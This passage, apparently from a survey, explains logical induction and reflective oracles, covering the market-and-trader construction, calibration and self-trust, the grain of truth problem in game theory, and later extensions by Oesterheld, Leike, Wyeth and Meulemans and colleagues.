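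In 1983, Daniel Garber suspected that a solution to logical omniscience would also help with the puzzle of "old evidence" in science. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit does not quite fit Newton's theory, and when general relativity explained the discrepancy, physicists took this as strong evidence for Einstein's theory. A perfect Bayesian, who updates strictly by the rules of probability, could not react that way, because she would already have scored every possible theory against the orbit.

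In 1990 Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. He also criticised the Dutch book argument, the usual defence of probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts as fair one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. According to the argument, only people who obey probability theory are safe from Dutch books. Eells pointed out that a bookie can build one simply by knowing a logical fact that his customer does not. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting the bookie's computing time.

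### Prices, traders and exploitation

Time in the market is measured in days. A deductive process is a program that adds theorems to a public record over time, and Dₙ is the record on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

The market gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on day n. One share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of 30%. An imaginary dealer must buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price.

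A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders every day. It is efficient if the time it takes to write its orders for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. The orders can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can cause only a tiny change in an order.

Many sentences never get a proof or a refutation, so the definition needs a way to value shares that never pay out. Call an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence a world. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Write Tᵢ for the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value of all its holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

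{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound and no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

Valuing shares by their worth in plausible worlds lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

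### A price stuck at 30 cents

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can generate quickly but whose proofs are long. Suppose the deductive process proves φₙ on day 10n, and the market always prices φₙ at 0.30 on day n.

An eager trader buys one share every day for 30 cents, and each share will eventually pay $1. But by day n the process has proved only a tenth of the sentences the trader has bought shares in. As far as anyone can tell from the record, the rest could all be false. If they were, the trader would have spent $0.30n on shares worth $0.10n, a loss of $0.20n. This possible loss grows without limit, so by the definition the trader does not exploit the market.

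A cautious trader buys a share in φ₁ on day 1 and waits for its proof. When the proof appears on day 10, the trader buys φ₁₀. When the proof of φ₁₀ appears on day 100, the trader buys φ₁₀₀, and so on. Trading this way, it never holds more than one share in an unproved sentence.

| Day | Cautious trader, worst case | Cautious trader, best case | Eager trader, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.30 | $0.70 | −$0.30 |
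| 10 | $0.40 | $1.40 | −$2.00 |
| 100 | $1.10 | $2.10 | −$20.00 |
| 1,000 | $1.80 | $2.80 | −$200.00 |

The cautious trader never risks more than 30 cents and its gains are unbounded, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these theorems at 0.30. The same strategy works against a price stuck at 0.90 or 0.99, but with smaller profits.

However, the cautious trader profits very slowly and has made only $6.30 after a billion days. This still counts as exploiting the market, because the definition requires only that profits be unbounded. This weak requirement matters a good deal for approximating a logical inductor.

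### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm has three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

1. List all the efficient traders. This takes a trick, because no program can tell in general whether another program is efficient. The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program overruns its limit or prints something that isn't an order, it places no order that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
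2. Cap each trader's losses. For each whole number b, Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that it can never be down more than b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has a floor under its losses, so some budget is large enough to leave its orders unchanged.
3. Combine them. TradingFirm adds up the orders of all the budgeted traders, giving the k-th trader with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weights shrink so fast that all the traders together can lose at most $2. If any one of them exploits the market, its share of the firm's profits eventually swamps those losses, and the firm exploits the market too.
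4. Set prices against the firm. MarketMaker starts from trial prices and asks what the firm would do. Where the firm would buy, the price goes up by the size of the order, to a maximum of 1. Where it would sell, the price goes down, to a minimum of 0. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that any continuous map of a cube into itself leaves some point where it was. So there are prices that this adjustment does not change.

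At those fixed prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make money. A computer can find the prices only approximately, so MarketMaker searches through rational numbers until the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1. Since the firm does not exploit the market, no efficient trader does either.

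Brouwer's theorem needs the orders to be continuous, and a self-referring sentence shows why. Let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must have a price at which it does neither. The price of χₙ on day n tends to 50 cents as n grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

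### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a system that reasons about mathematics. They designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and no efficient trader can exploit it. Those are two of the seventeen properties, and ten more followed as consequences.

Early learning of provable patterns is the property behind the 30-cent example. If an efficient program can print a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. There is no general proof of this, but one can prove it for any particular input by running the program. For all large enough n, the price of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" must be near 1 by day n, even if the run would finish much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to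 the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he could not check soon.

Other sequences have no pattern that anyone can use in time. For example, the n-th sentence might claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit by day n. A sequence of such sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient way of selecting sentences from it, including ways that use the market's own prices, the fraction of selected sentences that are true tends to p. The price of the n-th sentence on day n then tends to p, which is 0.10 for the digits if they are as unpredictable as they seem. If the price kept dropping below p by some fixed amount, a trader could buy each time. About a fraction p of its shares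 would pay out, so it would profit on average, and it could limit its risk by limiting its open bets.

This gives a kind of calibration. Among the sentences that the market prices at about 80%, about 80% are true in the long run, provided the long-run fraction exists, which it may not. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block has its own unpredictable digit, which every sentence in the block claims is even. The right price for every sentence is 0.50, but at the end of a long block, either most of the sentences so far are true or most are false, so 0.50 looks like a very poor forecast. Critch's slides for a 2016 talk on logical induction mention this as a surprise. A rational gambler seems to need calibration only on bets that settle quickly enough.

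The third theorem concerns a reasoner's trust in its own later opinions. Roughly, if the market learned that its future price for φ would be above p, its present price for φ would be at least about p. In symbols, with "now" for day n and "later" for some chosen later day,

E_now( φ · [P_later(φ) > p] ) ≳ p · E_now( [P_later(φ) > p] ).

E stands for the market's expected value, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows". The square bracket is nearly a yes-or-no test, rising smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later price moves from p to slightly above p.

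The smoothness matters because of sentences like χₙ. Let φ be "my later price will be below 0.50". Given that the later price is 0.50 or more, φ is false, so a reasoner should give it probability 0 and disagree with its future self. The theorem would forbid this disagreement if it used a sharp test, and would therefore be false, but the smooth test lets the market distrust its future price in exactly this case and still trust it in general.

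An agent that acts only on proofs cannot have even this much trust in itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. A logical inductor avoids the problem by relying on high probability instead of proof. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's price for "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1 as n grows. The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

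### What the authors left open

Garrabrant and colleagues ended with four open questions, which they stated as properties that a better theory should have:

- Steering. A user interested in Goldbach's conjecture cannot tell the algorithm to spend its effort there, and the algorithm has no way of deciding what to think about.
- Impossible suppositions. In 1993 a mathematician could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, strict logic allows anything to follow. A logical inductor may well give sensible answers before a proof arrives, but nobody had a guarantee of this.
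- Old evidence. The algorithm finds new theories only by running through every possible efficient pattern-finder, which is a long way from explaining how Einstein came up with one.
- Efficiency. They asked whether a cut-down version, with a few fast traders in a narrow domain and approximate prices, would learn logical patterns in practice.

They also suggested measuring the trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute its prices and how quickly the prices settle. Critch's slides add two questions, each in only a couple of words. The first is about minimal conditions, presumably a short list of simple axioms that would single out logical inductors as the axioms of probability theory single out coherent beliefs. The second is "mutual dominance", which is probably about whether the limiting prices of any two logical inductors stay within a constant factor of each other. The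 slides also list the limits of calibration as a subject of active research.

This list is much less inviting than the ten problems of Critch, Dennis and Russell. Most of the 2016 questions are requests for a better theory, and a newcomer could work on one for a year without knowing whether it had an answer. A theory that changes the problem has since partly answered the questions about steering and impossible suppositions. The questions about old evidence, minimal conditions and mutual dominance seem to be roughly as open as they were in 2016.

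### From pricing sentences to making choices

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer wanted a theory of choice for agents that aren't logically omniscient. Suppose one option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose. Nobody can do that, and it seems plainly rational to take the 0.6.

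Garrabrant and colleagues had expected that logical inductors could already replace omniscient reasoners in game theory and economics. Oesterheld and colleagues reject getting a theory of choice directly from a logical inductor by having the agent take whichever action the market's prices favour. Their reason is a difficulty that Garrabrant raised in 2017 about claims of the form "if I did this, that would happen". Bets on the results of an action that the agent never takes never settle, so traders lose nothing by being wrong about them, and nothing forces the market to correct its prices. The program in the first section that took five dollars instead of ten had the same weakness. Making the agent sometimes choose at random would fix this, since every action would get tried, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think that a rational agent should have to do so.

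Their own theory keeps the competition among efficient programs and drops the market in sentences. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward. The competing programs, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

1. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have a good reason for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and in those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

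Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always want to switch. The hypothesis "take the sure option, expect 0.5" is always correct about the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimates are therefore at least 0.5, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate in the long run. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure 0.5 in nearly every round.

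An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one with a poor record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The resulting agent does well when its rewards depend on the digits of π. It can also learn to cooperate with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it cares only about the current round. The theory does not guarantee cooperation, since any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone is also possible.

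Oesterheld and colleagues say that Garrabrant's work partly inspired theirs, and they cite a short conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). None of their main proofs uses a theorem about logical inductors. They borrowed a way of posing the problem, which is to define a rational agent by what no efficient program can do against it and then build the agent by letting all the efficient programs compete. This is step 3 on the scale, modelling a new puzzle on an old one. The team was mixed, with Demski at MIRI and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. They conjecture that logical inductors with added randomness could be used to build their agents. They leave open whether their own criterion can be strengthened to imply the coherence that logical inductors have.

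### Betting without a settlement date

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick, is an outside extension. They call Garrabrant's algorithm the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, restate it in their own notation with a small change in how traders pay, sketch the proof that no trader can exploit it, and then propose a rival to it.

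They study how to bet on a claim that no observation will ever settle. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it comes out true if one checks only the numbers up to t, because t is at least as large as all of them. A share that paid according to the numbers checked so far would therefore be worth $1 forever.

The solution adapts a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of "some" and "every". A share in "some number has property p" is an option. Its owner may swap it for a share in "one of these numbers has property p", choosing any finite list of numbers. A share in "every number has property p" is an obligation, and the opponent chooses the list. The swaps continue until they reach a sentence that a computer can check. Prices come from a population of polynomial-time programs with limited starting money, much as in the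 2016 algorithm.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have three objections to logical induction. The first is that it ignores the structure of sentences with "some" and "every", and so reveals nothing about how the probability of "7 has property p" relates to that of "some number has property p". This goes too far, because the first sentence implies the second, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices come to respect any such implication. But logical inductors do lack a narrower property, which Gaifman had also asked for. As a reasoner sees more and more confirming cases of "every number has property p", its belief in the general claim should approach certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues knew this, and they cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable procedure can have this property along with coherence in the limit. A critic who wants it therefore has to give up something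 else, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that the price in their market is no longer simply a trader's probability that the sentence is true.

Their second objection is that a logical inductor takes a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic as given, with no account of why anyone should believe it. That seems fair. An inductor over Peano arithmetic does come to assign high probability to stronger consistent theories having no short contradictions, but that is not enough reason to adopt one. Their third objection, that the method does not extend well beyond formal logic, is weaker, since Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the atomic sentences could also describe the pixels of a webcam image.

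### Is the criterion too strong to approximate?

A common complaint about logical induction is that no practical program could come near meeting its demands. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result that seems to support this. No computable function can give, for every theorem and every level below 100%, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If there were such a function, a program could use it to decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem. It would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a level whose deadline had passed with the price still below it on some later day. Prices of unprovable sentences settle below 100%, so one of the two searches must succeed. But no program can decide theoremhood for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

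Another of their theorems, however, shows that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. One could set every price to zero for the first million years. So no finite record of prices, however foolish, can show that a program is not a logical inductor. The criterion is very demanding in the infinite limit but does not constrain prices over any period an engineer could observe. This seems a more serious obstacle to approximation than the criterion's strength. Garrabrant and colleagues note that replacing polynomial-time traders with linear-time ones gives a weaker criterion and a faster algorithm, but this change does not solve the problem.

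Insiders have also made this complaint. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and David Krueger observed that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimates of how much computation a task needs. They wanted a theory that could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results, which logical induction cannot do.

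Garrabrant and colleagues never offered logical induction as a practical algorithm. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis, weights each by its simplicity and is uncomputable. Nobody runs Solomonoff's method, but its recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their own recipe would spread in the same way. Their experts are traders, who need not predict anything. A trader can notice that the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to less than $1 and profit from correcting them without knowing what φ means.

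The 2023 theory of choice is the best evidence that the recipe can be separated from its impractical parts. If all its hypotheses run within a given time bound, the auction exceeds that bound only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. It avoids MarketMaker's brute-force search for prices that account for all the traders at once, because it follows one winning bidder per round and needs no fixed point. In exchange, Oesterheld and colleagues gave up coherence across sentences. Their guarantees, like the market's, hold only in the limit.

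The conceptual defence holds up fairly well, and two groups have so far used the recipe to build something new. The analogy with Solomonoff would be much stronger if someone showed that a scaled-down market works. Garrabrant and colleagues described such an experiment in 2016, with constant- and linear-time traders and prices found by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues were still asking whether their theory could help to build better real-world systems.

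## How does a reflective oracle let agents predict each other, and who extended the result?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to facts it could work out with enough time. More time is not enough for two agents to predict each other, because each one's choice depends on the other's. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) described an imaginary device that would let them do so. Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who had also co-written the 2014 paper on FairBot, was at the University of California, Berkeley.

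### Why unlimited computing power is not enough

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have unlimited computing time, use no random numbers, and have each other's source code. Whatever they play, one of them loses and would have won by switching, so at least one must have failed to predict the other. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

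No program can predict the output of every program. Suppose one could, and call it Predict. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that runs Predict on Contrary itself, outputs 1 if Predict returns 0, and outputs 0 if Predict returns 1. Predict would be wrong about Contrary, which contradicts the assumption that it works for every program.

Making the predictor more powerful doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do in general. A program that can consult the oracle can predict every ordinary program, but it can't predict other programs that consult the oracle, because the argument about Contrary applies to them too.

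Game theorists avoid this problem by letting players choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, random or not, is a best reply to the others' strategies. Matching Pennies has exactly one, in which both players toss fair coins. But a game theorist has to list the players first, and Fallenstein and colleagues objected that real players are physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds. They wanted an agent that could treat an opponent as just another part of its surroundings.

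### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions of one kind: is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p? Here M is a program that can toss coins and can also put questions to the same oracle, and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
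- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

With such an oracle, a program can estimate another program's output probability to any desired accuracy. It queries the oracle at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. But it may never find the exact value, which is why Contrary fails.

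Suppose Contrary now asks the oracle whether Contrary outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. Contrary then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| If Contrary outputs 1 with probability | the oracle must answer | so Contrary outputs 1 with probability |
|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | yes | 0 |
| below 1/2 | no | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | yes or no, with any odds | 1/2, if the odds are even |

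Only the last row is consistent. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin, and Contrary outputs 1 half the time.

Some machines can run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. In the version of the definition that most later papers use, the oracle treats M as if it output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. This splits the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so every machine's output probabilities sum to 1.

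### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on what the machines output, which depends on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a consistent set of answers exists.

Start with two lists of guesses, right or wrong. One gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. Then correct both lists:

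1. For each question about M and p, compare p with M's listed probability. If M's probability is higher, change the oracle's probability of yes to 1. If it is lower, change it to 0. If the two are equal, any value between 0 and 1 will do.
2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If the machine stops there, its probability is 1 or 0, depending on what it outputs. If it tosses a coin, take the average of the listed probabilities for the two states it could reach. If it consults the oracle, take the same kind of average, weighted by the listed probability of yes. After any other step, copy the probability listed for its next state.

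If this correction can leave a pair of lists unchanged, the pair describes a reflective oracle. Brouwer's theorem, which is used to find a logical inductor's prices, is not enough to show that such a pair exists, because the correction allows a range of results when two probabilities are equal. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this case as long as the range has no gaps, and Ky Fan extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions. If the oracle had to give a definite yes or no at the threshold, the only possible results would be 0 and 1, and the proof would fail because of the gap between them.

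### From oracles to Nash equilibria

John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues found that agents who choose by consulting a reflective oracle play exactly these equilibria.

Take an agent that must choose between actions 0 and 1, and scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that simulates the world once with each action and then outputs 1 with probability

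(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

where u(a) is the utility that results from action a. This is more than 1/2 on average exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. For example, let action 0 bring $20, with utility 1, and action 1 bring $15, with utility 0.75. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

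The simulated world may contain other agents that choose the same way. This doesn't cause an endless regress, because each agent asks the oracle one question and never runs the others. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to the agents' questions follow its rules. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and all their randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

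Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, the oracle determines which they do. Fallenstein and colleagues also showed how to turn certain finite sets of questions into a game whose equilibria give the right answers, so one can build that part of an oracle with any method of finding equilibria.

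The agents in this theory follow causal decision theory, so they evaluate an action only by what it causes. Two FairBots would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but these agents defect, even against exact copies of themselves, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

MIRI announced the first results in April 2015 in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*. Later that year, Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares, all at MIRI, extended the idea to agents that make a long sequence of decisions, so this extension came from inside MIRI.

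### The grain of truth problem

Economists had been stuck on a related question for over twenty years. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the strategies the others might be using. The player updates this prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to it. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. They called this condition a grain of truth.

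The grain of truth condition is very hard to meet. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on. The condition can fail if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks her opponent may be using tit-for-tat might want to cooperate after a defection to restart cooperation, which none of these strategies does. Adding her strategy to the class changes her opponent's beliefs and therefore his best reply, which may also be missing from the class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies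 to beliefs about that same class.

Several results suggested that no interesting class could exist. In 1997 and 2005 John Nachbar proved that in games such as Matching Pennies, no class can meet four conditions together:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For each random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
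- Every player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

In 2001 Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young added tiny random amounts to the payoffs of games such as Matching Pennies. A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The added amounts almost always break such ties, so she does not randomize, and an opponent who could predict her would exploit her. The players therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

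The problem also affects AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI applies Solomonoff's method of prediction to action. Its hypotheses are the environments that a program could generate, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Two AIXIs in one world therefore lack a grain of truth about each other, and they are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

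### The solution of 2016

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, replaced AIXI's environments with a larger class: every environment that a machine with access to one particular reflective oracle can generate. Jan Leike was at the Australian National University, so this is a mixed extension. The argument has three steps:

1. A Bayesian agent's predictions average over all the environments in the class. The oracle gives every machine proper probabilities, including machines that may never stop, so another machine with the oracle can compute this average. The agent's predictions are therefore in the class too.
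2. For any environment in the class, some machine with the oracle plays an optimal strategy. It works out the values of two actions and compares them with a single question, as the agent with the $20 did. If they tie, the oracle may choose at random.
3. An environment made up of a game and several such agents is therefore itself in the class, and each agent gives it positive probability from the start.

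Random tie-breaking matters because it can lead agents that maximize expected reward to mix heads and tails as the equilibrium requires. A Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best reply, but such replies are typically outside the class. The optimal strategy inside the class leaves ties to the oracle.

Having a grain of truth is not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In Leike and colleagues' example, a game of Matching Pennies, the player who wins on matches repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds but could win all of them. Each player starts out nearly certain that any change of behaviour will bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments or discovers the mistake.

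Their main theorem therefore uses Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to correct beliefs like those in the example. In any computable environment with several agents, the probability that each agent is playing a nearly best reply then tends to 1. Agents in equilibrium need not cooperate, since two players who always defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are also in equilibrium.

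Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, although nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. For example, whether a program ever stops is limit-computable, because one can guess that it won't, run it, and change the guess if it stops.

The method builds the oracle from finite tables of answers. The k-th table covers the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A computer can check a table by running the machines in those questions for k steps and looking for answers that break the rules. If the table passes, the method extends it to k + 1 questions. If no extension passes, the method goes back and tries another table. Because each size has finitely many tables, the method revises each one only finitely often, and the tables converge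 to a reflective oracle.

The 2015 proof used the axiom of choice to show that an oracle exists, but gave no way to find one. Because a limit-computable oracle exists, a program can approximate the agents' strategies as well. Limit-computability also implies that reflective oracles can't decide in general whether programs stop. If they could, a machine could use one to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about that machine, and then do the opposite.

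Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain how the class escapes the impossibility results. The class breaks Nachbar's condition about deterministic strategies. If all the machines are numbered, a strategy can use the oracle in round t to find out what machine t would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some machine t, so in round t it takes an action that this strategy never takes. The class is also countable, so it cannot include all of Foster and Young's payoffs, which can be any real numbers. Finally, the oracle's freedom in answering questions about machines that never stop gives it enough influence on the agents' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value.

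The reply to Foster and Young is fair, but it narrows the result, which still gives no guarantee to a player whose payoffs are arbitrary real numbers.

### From 2016 to 2023

The Future of Humanity Institute described the 2016 paper as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. Leike included the work in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (November 2016). Searches of the preprint server arXiv find no paper on reflective oracles between the thesis and August 2025, though they would miss forum posts. In their history of the problem, Wyeth and colleagues go straight from the 2016 paper to their own.

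The earliest sign of new work on the oracles is a grant that Cole Wyeth, later at the University of Waterloo, received in September 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI. The grant partly paid for his paper with Hutter, Leike and Taylor, which is dated September 2024, though later papers cite it as a 2025 work. Taylor also worked on the original result, so the extension came from a mix of original and outside researchers.

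Wyeth and colleagues found that Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. For that case, Leike and colleagues had only remarked that the 1993 theorem applied, without constructing the class of strategies it needs. They had also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which turned out to be unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues constructed the class, gave the proof, and extended the oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs.

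### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues also answered a question from outside the original circle. In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that does not plan far ahead. It predicts its own later actions from its beliefs about what strategy it is following, then picks the action that looks best if it goes on to act as predicted. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would come to behave like AIXI. Their argument assumed that Self-AIXI's strategy was among those it considered possible for itself, but they did not construct a class of strategies that satisfied this. This is the grain of truth problem with one agent as both predictor and predicted, and Wyeth and colleagues showed that the reflective-oracle class solves it. They did not address a further technical condition, that Self-AIXI behaves reasonably in situations it never reaches.

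Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter, neither of whom counts as an insider, studied an agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. They proved that the agent's behaviour lies outside the hypotheses it considers, and that it fails to learn some sequences built to exploit this. These problems can arise when such an agent has no reflective oracle.

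Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed the same kind of agent into a general theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of the thirteen authors, who included Hutter, were at Google. None had co-written the 2015 paper or, as far as their affiliations show, worked at MIRI, so this is an outside extension, and by far the largest extension of reflective oracles. They took the term "embedded agency" from Demski and Garrabrant.

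In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, a hypothesis is a program for a whole universe, which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent can therefore learn about other agents from its own choices. If two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can reason that its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate. This is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what an agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. It leads to cooperation where the causal theory of 2015 led to defection, and neither copy has to read the other's code, as FairBot does. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that a prior favouring short programs always leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe of similar agents takes less code to describe.

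Meulemans and colleagues defined a new kind of equilibrium for such agents, in which each plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to this equilibrium. To supply the grain of truth, they extended reflective oracles to whole universes and also built an alternative called a reflective universal inductor.

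A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine, but the new oracle answers questions only about the agent's own predictions. A program can ask whether, given the history so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 (or 0) is greater than p. Those predictions average over all the programs that can consult the oracle, so the definition is circular again. The oracle may again answer at random when the probability is exactly p, and Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists. But a program has to fix how many questions it may ask before each bit it outputs. An agent can therefore plan any fixed number of steps ahead but, unlike an agent with a reflective oracle, cannot plan over an infinite future.

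The extension to whole universes uses the 2015 result directly, so it is step 2 on the scale. The reflective universal inductor, which is step 3, puts a new self-reference problem in the same form as the old one and solves it with random answers at a threshold.

### Learning half a pattern

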